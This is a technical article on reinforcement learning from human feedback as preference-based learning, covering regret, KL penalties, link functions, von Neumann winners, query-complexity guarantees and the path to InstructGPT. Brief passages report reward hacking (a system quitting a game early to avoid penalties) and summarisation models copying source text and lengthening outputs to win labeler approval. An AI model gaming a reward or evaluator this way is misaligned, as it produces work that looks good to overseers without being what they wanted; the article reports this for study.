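# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as preference-based learning, and the 2022 InstructGPT results

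## Background: reinforcement learning, language models and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system using people's judgments about which of its outputs is better. A separate model learns to predict these judgments, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this model scores highly. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a large language model, into InstructGPT, a version that follows written instructions.

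Researchers in reinforcement learning theory had already posed the underlying problem, which they called preference-based learning. The task is to find a good way of behaving when an observer reveals only which of two behaviours is better, without scoring either. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace modern RLHF to two 2011 papers on this problem and note that "RLHF" at first meant the same thing as preference-based learning. They use the term more broadly, to cover corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language as well as comparisons. The 2022 InstructGPT work is RLHF in the narrower sense, in which developers fit a reward model to comparisons and train a policy against it.

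### Acting, reward and regret

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act by trial and error. The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a numerical reward r(s, a) for taking that action in that state, and an episode length H, the number of steps before the process restarts. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

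A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions. The value of the policy is the total reward it earns per episode on average:

V(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

The average is over the randomness in both the policy's choices and the transitions. Much of the literature allows episodes that never end and multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ below 1, which keeps the sum finite.

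For example, a cleaning robot with H = 2 starts in a hall and can head for the kitchen or the study. The kitchen door sticks one time in five, which leaves the robot in the hall. On the second step the robot cleans wherever it is, for a reward of 10 in the kitchen, 6 in the study and 0 in the hall. Heading for the kitchen has a value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and heading for the study has a value of 6, so the kitchen is the better choice even though it sometimes yields no reward.

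The robot does not know these numbers at the start. Suppose it tries each room once and the kitchen door happens to stick. Its record now shows 0 for the kitchen and 6 for the study, and if it always repeats whatever has paid best so far, it will clean the study for ever. To escape, it has to explore, which means choosing actions that look worse at the moment because they may turn out better. Exploration costs reward while it lasts, and regret is the measure of that cost. If V* is the value of the best policy and π_k is the policy in use during episode k, the regret after K episodes is

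Regret(K) = (V* − V(π₁)) + (V* − V(π₂)) + … + (V* − V(π_K)).

The robot stuck in the study loses 2 per episode, so its regret grows linearly and reaches 200 after a hundred episodes. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Another measure of learning is sample complexity, the amount of experience an algorithm needs before it can, with high probability, name a policy whose value is within some small ε of the best. It does not count losses during learning. When people provide the feedback, it is useful to count questions to them separately from steps in the environment, because human answers are harder to get than simulated steps. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes an algorithm with a separate bound on each. The leading term of each bound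 grows as 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples both.

When the horizon H is 1, the Markov decision process becomes a contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a reward, and the episode ends. The learner's actions don't affect which context comes next, so it doesn't need to plan ahead, but it still needs to explore.

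### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To write a response it draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, computes a new distribution and draws again, until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_n) to a prompt x is therefore a product:

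π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_{n−1})

If a model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in turn, it produces that reply 9 per cent of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that such a model is already a policy in the sense above, before any reinforcement learning.

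Text generation can be treated as a decision problem in two ways. In the first, each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) took this approach to train summarisation models, with a reward given only once the summary was complete. In the second, the whole response is a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that many RLHF methods make this simplification and treat prompts as independent of one another. The two descriptions assign every policy the same value because the current state and chosen token fully determine the next state, and the reward comes only at the end.

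The problem looks much larger when a whole continuation counts as one action. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in some of their tasks it wrote continuations of 24 tokens. That makes more than 10^112 possible actions for every prompt. No learner could try more than a tiny fraction of them, and RLHF on text is practical only because training starts from a policy that already puts most of its probability on sensible sentences.

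Pretraining supplies that policy. Developers adjust the model's parameters to minimise the average of −log π(next token | preceding text) over a very large body of text. A model that predicts text well has to pick up grammar, a good deal of factual knowledge and the conventions of many kinds of writing. But it learns to continue text as its training data would, and the likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question.

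Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same kind of objective to a smaller, more carefully made collection of prompts and good responses written by people, which the model learns to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues list several weaknesses of this objective. It does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It pushes the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones. The model also trains on text written by people but continues its own text at run time, so small deviations can lead to situations that the demonstrations never covered. Liu and colleagues add that it is costly to have people write good responses, and that there is seldom one correct answer when it comes to tone or harmlessness.

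Training beyond this point moves the policy away from its SFT starting point, and RLHF needs a measure of how far. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy ρ it is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

the average, over responses that π produces, of the log of how much more probable π makes them than ρ does. Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training raises "yes" to 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368, in units called nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric: with the two policies swapped, the same example gives 0.511. And if π ever produces a response to which ρ gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite.

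The divergences at individual tokens add up, on average, over a longer response. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues held the total at about 8 nats for 24-token continuations. That is a third of a nat per token, slightly less than a shift from 50/50 to 90/10 at every step, but it makes a typical continuation about 3,000 times more probable than before (e^8 ≈ 2,981). RLHF usually subtracts a multiple β of this divergence from the reward. This KL penalty preserves some variety in the model's responses and keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

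### Why comparisons

Reinforcement learning requires a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one for most things people want from a machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, for which the reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* uses the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who is president, the question of which poem is better has no factual answer, but readers can still prefer one.

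When designers do choose a number for a reward, it can be close to arbitrary. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a medical treatment problem in which the patient's death carries a reward of −60. Any such number determines how much risk of death an algorithm will accept for other benefits. At −60, it will accept an extra percentage point of risk for any benefit worth more than 0.6 in reward, whether or not any doctor would. In the follow-up article, *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) object more generally that such numbers often exist only because the algorithms require them.

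A plausible reward can also fail when a system optimises for it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a system finds behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designers intended, such as quitting a game early to avoid later penalties.

People are inconsistent when asked to supply the scores themselves. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially for simulated robots, and Ziegler and colleagues found the same with text in early trials. These are reports of working practice more than measurements of human judges. Christiano and colleagues also ran a controlled test of the learning algorithm, using perfect artificial feedback. The algorithm did much better with comparisons than with scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently ahead on Atari video games. Comparing also takes less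 skill than demonstrating, since a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform one.

Comparisons are easier to make, but they can still be unreliable. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four texts, where random guessing would give 25 per cent agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38 per cent of the time on one task and 46 per cent on another. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labelers closely and used pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time.

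Consistent comparisons also leave out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose an observer of the cleaning robot always prefers a clean kitchen to a clean study, and either to a clean hall. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0 fit that ordering, and so do 10, 9 and 0. Trying for the kitchen yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, which beats a certain 6 for the study but not a certain 9. The ordering alone therefore doesn't determine whether the sticking door is worth the risk. Inconsistency among human judges helps, because if people pick the kitchen 98 times in 100, the gap is presumably wider than if they pick it 73 times in 100. Abdelkareem and colleagues make the same point about the algorithm described above, which needs noisy preferences to single out one optimal policy.

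### A short history

The mathematical study of learning from comparisons while acting began with search engines. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) studies a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods and infers from users' clicks which method they prefer. The search engine's regret is the share of users who would have preferred the best method to the ones being tested. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues; journal version 2012) gives an algorithm for K fixed options whose expected regret after T comparisons grows only as (K/ε) log T, where ε is the amount by which the best option's probability of beating the runner-up exceeds one half.

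Dueling bandits have no states or sequences of actions. Two groups independently added both in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate a series of policies while an expert ranked each against the earlier ones, then fitted an estimate of policy quality to the rankings. Cheng and colleagues compared actions within a state, though their experiments used simulated preferences. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) improved the choice of demonstrations and needed only a couple of dozen rankings on two small test problems.

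Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

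Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to pretrained language models in 2019. They used 5,000 comparisons to change the style of GPT-2's continuations, and people preferred the new continuations to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. But when they used 60,000 comparisons to train models for summarisation, the models mostly copied sentences from the source, perhaps because copying was an easy way to satisfy labelers who were checking for accuracy.

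Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation in 2020 with larger models and closer supervision of the labelers. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback, to the original Reddit posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times the size that had only supervised fine-tuning. Part of the advantage of human feedback came from longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, preference rates for the models trained with human feedback fell by about five percentage points. In 2022 OpenAI applied much the same procedure to a wide range of instructions to produce InstructGPT.

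## The preference-based learning problem and what counts as solving it

Preference-based learning takes a Markov decision process and hides the reward. The learner chooses actions and sees which states follow, but it never sees r(s, a). In place of rewards it has a comparison oracle, the formal stand-in for a human judge. In the definition that Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use, the oracle takes two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ and returns 1, meaning that τ₁ is better, with probability

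P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ( r(τ₁) − r(τ₂) )

and returns 0 otherwise. Here r(τ) is the reward of the whole trajectory, and σ is the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning the comparison.

A link function σ rises with the difference z between the two trajectories' rewards and equals 1/2 when the rewards are equal. It also satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so the order of the trajectories doesn't matter. The usual choice is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 per cent. Some proofs use a linear link, σ(z) = 1/2 + cz. A judge who never makes a mistake corresponds to a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0.

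In each round, the learner picks two policies, runs each for one episode and may then submit the two resulting trajectories to the oracle. Wang and colleagues let it submit only trajectories it has produced, because people may be unable to judge artificial inputs such as random pixels. The learner therefore has to reach two outcomes before it can find out how people rank them, so exploration remains as much of a problem as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

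Besides sample complexity, researchers track query complexity, the number of calls to the oracle. An algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a learner that submits every pair of trajectories it produces to the oracle wastes human effort on comparisons whose answers it could have predicted.

Hiding the reward also rules out many standard reinforcement learning methods. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that methods such as Q-learning estimate the value of each action from observed rewards, and here there are none. The learner can recover r only up to a constant, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward leaves every comparison probability unchanged, but this doesn't affect the choice between policies. The oracle also gives only a single bit about two whole trajectories,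 without indicating which steps made one of them better. Working that out is called credit assignment.

### Two definitions of success

If an underlying reward exists, the goal is the one from ordinary reinforcement learning: a policy whose value is within ε of the best, or low regret along the way. Since the learner runs two policies in every round, both count towards the regret:

Regret(K) = Σ_k [ (V* − V(π_k)) + (V* − V(π′_k)) ]

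where π_k and π′_k are the two policies of round k. Some papers halve this sum.

The existence of a reward is a strong assumption about people. It implies that if τ₁ wins at least half its comparisons with τ₂, and τ₂ wins at least half with τ₃, then τ₁ wins at least half with τ₃. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which human preferences broke this rule. They therefore also study general preferences, where each pair can have any probability M(τ, τ′) as long as M(τ, τ′) + M(τ′, τ) = 1.

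With general preferences there may be no best option. Suppose a system can give a brief, a thorough or a friendly reply to a request, and people choose the brief reply over the thorough one, the thorough one over the friendly one, and the friendly one over the brief one, each 80 per cent of the time. No assignment of rewards fits this pattern, because the brief reply would need a higher reward than the thorough one, and so a higher reward than the friendly one, but the friendly one would also need a higher reward than the brief one. Whichever reply the system always gives, people would choose one of the others over it 80 per cent of the time.

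A system that picks each of the three replies with equal probability does better. Against an opponent that always gives the brief reply, its win probability is 0.5 when it also gives the brief reply, 0.2 when it gives the thorough one and 0.8 when it gives the friendly one, which averages to 0.5. By symmetry, its win probability is also 0.5 against either of the other replies and against any mixture of the three. This randomised policy is the von Neumann winner, meaning that it wins at least half the time against every other policy.

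Formally, the problem is a game in which one player picks a policy π and the other picks π′. The first player's payoff is the probability that the oracle prefers the trajectory produced by π to the one produced by π′. A policy π* is a von Neumann winner if both players using π* is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching to another policy. This equilibrium always exists if policies may randomise, even when no single option beats all the others.

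The odds depend on the strengths of the preferences in the cycle. Suppose the brief reply beats the thorough one with probability 0.9, the thorough beats the friendly with probability 0.7, and the friendly beats the brief with probability 0.6. The margins over one half are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. In a three-way cycle, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the von Neumann winner gives the brief reply 2/7 of the time, the thorough one 1/7 and the friendly one 4/7. Against an opponent that always gives the brief reply, the thorough reply loses by 0.4 with weight 1/7 and the friendly one wins by 0.1 with weight 4/7, so the two cancel. The friendly reply gets the largest share, even though its one win is the narrowest of the three, mainly because it has to offset the thorough reply's losses to the brief one.

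A learner can only approximate the winner. Wang and colleagues measure the error by the duality gap, which for a policy π is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against π minus the lowest win rate π achieves against any opponent. These two rates sum to one, so if the gap is ε, no opponent beats π with probability above 1/2 + ε/2. In the symmetric example, always giving the brief reply has a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the even mixture has a gap of zero.

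When an underlying reward exists and transitions are deterministic, the reward-maximising policy is also a von Neumann winner. When transitions are random, it may not be. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a risky policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while a safe policy always earns 0.01. The risky policy earns ten times as much on average, but a judge who compares single trajectories without error prefers the safe policy 90 per cent of the time, so the safe policy is the von Neumann winner of the two.

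Xu and colleagues also prove that an error-free judge with an ordinary reward function can produce cycles between policies. To illustrate, suppose policy A earns 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, policy B earns 1, 6 or 8, and policy C earns 3, 5 or 7. A has the higher reward in five of its nine possible pairings with B, as does B against C and C against A, although all three policies average 5. The judge's preferences are consistent, but a cycle arises because each comparison uses a single random outcome from each policy and ignores how far apart the two rewards are.

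### When comparisons cannot identify the best policy

Even when an underlying reward exists, a ranking may not determine which risks are worth taking, as with the cleaning robot and the sticking door. Wang and colleagues prove that when the judge makes no errors, even unlimited data may not determine this. In their example, the judge always ranks three possible final outcomes in the same order. One action always leads to the middle outcome, while the other leads to the best or the worst with equal probability.

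Suppose treatment for a bad knee can lead to full recovery, a limp or a wheelchair. Physiotherapy always leaves a limp, while surgery is equally likely to lead to full recovery or a wheelchair. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the judge's ranking perfectly and make surgery worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25, which is worse than physiotherapy's 0. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit the ranking equally well but make surgery worth +0.25, which is better than physiotherapy. More comparisons of these outcomes can't help, since the judge would give the same answers under either set of rewards.

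The difficulty is that the oracle compares outcomes that have happened, not the gambles that led to them. A patient could say whether the coin flip is worth taking, but that would be comparing policies, not trajectories. If the learner submits one trajectory from surgery and one from physiotherapy, the oracle prefers the surgery trajectory half the time under either set of rewards.

Inconsistent judges do reveal something about distances, but to convert their error rates into rewards the learner has to know the link function. Wang and colleagues show this with a second example. The best outcome beats the middling one 70 per cent of the time, the middling beats the worst 80 per cent of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3 per cent of the time. Two link functions explain all three numbers. One is logistic. The other rises with a slope of 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and with a slope of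 0.516 beyond it. They imply different rewards:

| Outcome | Reward under the logistic link | Reward under the bent link |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Middling | 0 | 0 |
| Worst | −1.386 | −0.3 |

Suppose the risky action leads to the best outcome with probability 0.61 and the worst with probability 0.39. (The printed proof swaps these two probabilities, but then the safe action is better under both links.) Under the logistic link, the risky action has an expected value of 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024, so the safe action, which guarantees the middling outcome, is better. Under the bent link, the risky action has an expected value of 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = +0.005, so it is better. So a learner that knows the transitions and every comparison probability exactly still can't tell which action to take.

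The problem is much less severe in the second example, where the link functions lead to different choices only if the chance of the best outcome is between 0.600 and 0.621, and the loss from choosing wrongly is small. With an error-free judge, the right choice is uncertain whatever the odds of the gamble. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the middling one could be worth anything in between, so some rewards that fit the ranking favour the gamble and others don't. In practice, assuming a slightly wrong link function may do little harm, but judges who always agree about everything provide no information about risk.

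Both examples also depend on random transitions. If the learner can bring about any outcome with certainty, it should choose the one that ranks highest, and the distances don't matter. Xu and colleagues show that an error-free judge is not a problem for their method when transitions are deterministic. Transitions in text generation are deterministic, so for a single prompt, the ranking of responses is enough to identify the best one. The distances matter again when training weighs reward against a KL penalty.

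To rule out both kinds of failure, Wang and colleagues assume that the learner knows σ and that the slope of σ is at least some α > 0 for all possible reward differences. The logistic function meets this condition, but its slope becomes very small at large differences, which considerably affects the number of queries.

### Guarantees for learners that choose what to compare

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe is the first regret guarantee for this problem. Their algorithm keeps one probability distribution over the unknown transitions and another over the unknown rewards. In each round, it samples transitions and rewards from these distributions and computes the best policy for them, then does the same again to get a second policy. It runs both policies, observes which trajectory the judge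 prefers, and updates the distributions. While the algorithm is uncertain, the two samples tend to differ, so it explores. As it becomes more certain, both policies converge on the best one.

Novoseller and colleagues bound the expected regret by S√(2AT log A) for S states, A actions and T time steps. The bound holds only asymptotically, so it gives no figure for any particular number of rounds. It applies to regret averaged over worlds drawn from the learner's prior beliefs, not to the worst case, and it requires the linear link function. In simulations on three small problems, the algorithm performed almost as well as a similar method that could see the rewards. In one of these problems, the six-state RiverSwim, a small reward nearby can distract the learner from a larger one further away. Most versions of the algorithm did better there with moderately noisy judgments than with almost noiseless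 ones. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of escaping the nearby reward when noise is very low.

Xu and colleagues replaced the asymptotic guarantee with a finite one and dropped the linear link. They assume instead that if one policy's value from a given state exceeds another's by v, its trajectories are preferred with probability at least 1/2 + C₀v, for a fixed constant C₀. This excludes cases such as the risky policy that has a higher value but usually loses the comparison.

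Their simplest algorithm uses a simulator that can start from any state, and it works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state at that step, it uses a dueling bandit algorithm to find the action that wins most comparisons. It then moves one step earlier. To compare two actions there, it takes each action, follows the choices already made for the remaining steps, and submits the two partial trajectories to the judge. It repeats this back to the first step, which completes the policy. The algorithm needs on the order of H³SA/ε² simulator steps and H²SA/ε² comparisons, times a logarithmic factor. Any algorithm needs at least order SA/ε² comparisons.

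These numbers are large even for small problems. With 100 states, 10 actions, episodes of 10 steps and ε = 0.1 on a scale where the best policy's value is at most 1, H²SA/ε² is ten million comparisons and the lower bound is 100,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Without a simulator, the learner also has to reach each state before it can compare actions there. Xu and colleagues get it there by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state.

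Text has more possible states than an algorithm could ever visit, so an algorithm that treats every state separately won't work. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) describes each trajectory by d numerical features and assumes that its score is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights and a logistic link between scores and preferences. The features can depend on the whole trajectory, so the score need not be a sum of rewards for single steps. When it isn't, the best policy may have to depend on the full history.

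In each round, their algorithm estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and discards every policy that another policy clearly beats, given the remaining uncertainty. It then runs the two remaining policies whose expected features differ most in the directions where the weights are least certain. Both could plausibly be the best policy, so running them sacrifices little reward, and comparing them is as informative as possible about the weights.

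If the transitions are known, the regret after T rounds grows as d√T, ignoring logarithms and constants. The average regret per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Lower bounds for simpler problems with numerical rewards also grow as d√T, so learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards doesn't worsen the rate. If the transitions are unknown, the regret still grows as √T, but the bound has extra terms that grow with the number of states and actions.

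Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, drop the assumption of an underlying reward. They assume only that the comparison probabilities and the transitions each belong to a known class of functions. They measure the complexity of each class by its eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a learner can be badly wrong about a new case after fitting all the earlier ones. Since there is no reward, they define the regret of a policy as the amount by which the best policy's probability of beating it exceeds one half. Their regret bound after K episodes is √K times a polynomial in complexity and episode length, and in the linear case it nearly matches a lower bound they also prove.

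Chen and colleagues assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. Wang and colleagues observe that such a policy, called the von Neumann winner, always exists because these policies may randomise. The guarantee therefore also covers cyclic preferences.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Each of these papers presents a special algorithm with its own proof. Wang and colleagues asked whether that is necessary, since there are already many good algorithms for visible rewards. For preferences with an underlying reward, they propose a preference-to-reward interface, a program that sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the human judges. The algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory as usual, and the interface supplies a number.

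The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. It runs a random policy once to get a reference trajectory τ₀, with which it will compare all other trajectories. When the algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory τ, the interface proceeds as follows.

1. If it has already labelled τ, it returns the same number.
2. Otherwise it computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every remaining candidate r. If all the answers lie within a small tolerance of each other, it returns one of them, and no person is involved.
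3. If the candidates disagree by more than that, it submits τ and τ₀ to the oracle m times and records the share of comparisons that τ wins.
4. It inverts the link function to turn this share into a reward difference, and returns the result.
5. It discards the candidates that fit the accumulated answers poorly.

Suppose τ wins 73 of 100 comparisons against τ₀ and the link is logistic. The interface returns ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99 and then keeps only candidates that put τ about one unit above τ₀. These candidates will often agree about other trajectories too, so later requests need fewer queries. The eluder dimension of the candidate set limits how many times they can disagree by a large amount about a new trajectory. Measuring every reward relative to τ₀ shifts them all by the same constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

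The rewards that the interface supplies are slightly wrong, so the reinforcement learning algorithm has to tolerate small errors. If it still finds an ε-optimal policy when every reward is off by up to g(ε), Wang and colleagues prove that it finds one with the interface too, using exactly as many episodes as it would with true rewards. The number of queries is at most of order

d² / ( α² g(ε)² )

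apart from logarithms, where d is the eluder dimension of the candidate rewards (allowing for the unknown constant) and α is the smallest slope of the link function. The number of episodes doesn't appear in this expression. If the environment is hard to explore but the reward is simple, the learner may need a great many episodes and still put only a modest number of questions to people.

When there are few states and actions and people compare single steps, the interface with a standard algorithm needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, the same as with visible rewards, and on the order of H²S²A²/(α²ε²) queries. Wang and colleagues compare this with two more obvious approaches. One is to submit every trajectory to people, which would also work, but the number of queries would grow with the number of episodes, and training would have to wait for each answer. The other is to learn the whole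 reward function first and then train on it, as in the 2022 InstructGPT work. Without a good initial collection of trajectories, gathering the data for this is at least as hard as the original reinforcement learning problem, because the learner doesn't yet know what matters and has to visit everything that might.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than learning from rewards. This follows directly from the theorem for the number of episodes, but the case is weaker for the number of queries because of the factor 1/α². When one trajectory wins almost every comparison, it is clear which is better, but hard to estimate by how much. Under the logistic link, if τ is truly better than τ₀ by 1, it should win 73.1 per cent of comparisons, and an observed share one percentage point too low lowers the estimated difference by 0.05. If τ is truly better by 5,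 it should win 99.3 per cent, and the same error lowers the estimate by 0.92.

The bound has to allow for the most lopsided comparison possible. If each of H steps can earn up to 1, two trajectories can differ by H in total reward, and the reciprocal of the slope at that point is 2 + e^H + e^(−H). For H = 10 this is about 22,000, and its square, which appears in the bound, is about 490 million. Wang and colleagues describe this exponential growth as an open problem and conjecture that a finer analysis, using the slope near the comparisons the learner actually makes, could reduce it. If the total reward of a trajectory always lies between 0 and 1, the reciprocal of the slope never exceeds 5.1, however many steps there are. For language models that receive one score per response, this factor therefore depends on the spread of the scores and not on the number of tokens.

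The theorem also assumes that m comparisons of the same pair give m independent answers. One person asked the same question fifty times will probably repeat the first answer, while fifty different people will give varied answers, but then the link function describes disagreement among people more than one person's error. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own extension to rankings of K trajectories. In theory, such rankings cut the number of queries by a factor of up to K, but only because the model treats the pairs within one ranking as independent.

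General preferences need a different method because there is no underlying reward for an interface to recover. Wang and colleagues make two copies of the environment and put one learner in each. If people's preferences depend only on the final state, as they might for a robot that cleans a kitchen, the learners can be ordinary algorithms designed for rewards that change from one episode to the next. After each episode, the oracle compares the two final states. The learner with the preferred state gets a reward of 1, the other gets 0, and earlier steps earn nothing. As both improve against each other, their average behaviour approaches the von Neumann winner. With small numbers of states and actions, this takes order S²AH³/ε² episodes, a factor of S more than the bound for visible rewards, and each episode requires a human comparison. The claim that comparisons add little difficulty is therefore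 weaker without an underlying reward. It is unknown whether an ordinary algorithm with a single learner could solve the general problem.

### Computation and the price of a question

A bound on the number of episodes or queries doesn't limit the computing time between them. According to Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, the earlier algorithms with worst-case regret guarantees, including that of Chen and colleagues, are computationally intractable even for problems with few states and actions. These algorithms keep a list of all policies that might still be the best and search it for the most informative pair. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are 4^20, or about a trillion, policies that assign one action to each state. Dynamic programming, the standard shortcut, works backwards one step at a time and doesn't apply to a search for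 two policies that differ as much as possible.

Wu and Sun avoid the search by adding random noise to the estimated reward and to the estimated values of actions, then computing the best policy for these perturbed estimates by dynamic programming. The noise is larger where there are fewer data, so the algorithm sometimes explores options it has little data on. Each comparison is between a trajectory from the new policy and one from the previous round's policy. Wu and Sun recommend this over drawing both trajectories from the same policy, as Christiano and colleagues did, because a nearly deterministic policy produces two similar trajectories, and comparing them provides little information. Theirs was the first algorithm for this problem to combine polynomial running time with a worst-case regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They proved these bounds for linear problems,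 in which known features determine both rewards and transitions.

The same algorithm samples pairs of reward functions that reflect its current uncertainty, and asks a person to compare two trajectories only if the paired functions' estimates of the difference in reward between them differ, on average, by more than a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of queries but increases regret. Over T rounds, for any β up to 1/2, the regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of queries as T^(2β). Leaving out constants, 10,000 rounds with β = 1/2 give a regret of 100 with 10,000 queries, while β = 1/4 gives a regret of 1,000 with 100 queries. A lower bound from earlier work on contextual dueling bandits shows that no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff in the worst case. The constants can be large, however, because the regret bound includes a term that grows as the number of features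 to the power 8.5.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended randomised exploration beyond linear transitions. They assume access to a subroutine that finds a near-optimal policy for any given reward, and their algorithm calls it with randomly perturbed estimates of the true reward. The algorithm needs on the order of κd³/ε² queries to find an ε-optimal policy, where d is the number of reward features and κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the link function. By their account, the interface of Wang and colleagues needs on the order of κ²d³/ε². The new bound is therefore smaller by a factor of κ, which is 22,000 in the ten-step example above, but it still contains one factor of κ and so grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

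They also designed a second version of the algorithm that sends out questions in batches, because people can't answer one at a time while a computer waits. It collects trajectory pairs until they contain substantially more information than before, then selects the most informative ones to send out together. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and many people can work on a batch at once. In the worst case, a regret of order √T still requires order T queries, as Wu and Sun's trade-off implies. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the version that selected its questions performed about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward, and it needed far fewer queries than the versions without selection. The task's own reward function, not people, supplied the judgments in this test.

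All of these guarantees assume that every answer comes from the same oracle. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies M sources, such as different labelers or automated judges, that each answer every question. Each source's answer probabilities may deviate from an ideal oracle's, but the paper assumes that these deviations total at most ω per source over all K episodes. Its algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where such deviations could do the most damage, and its regret grows as √(K/M) + ω.

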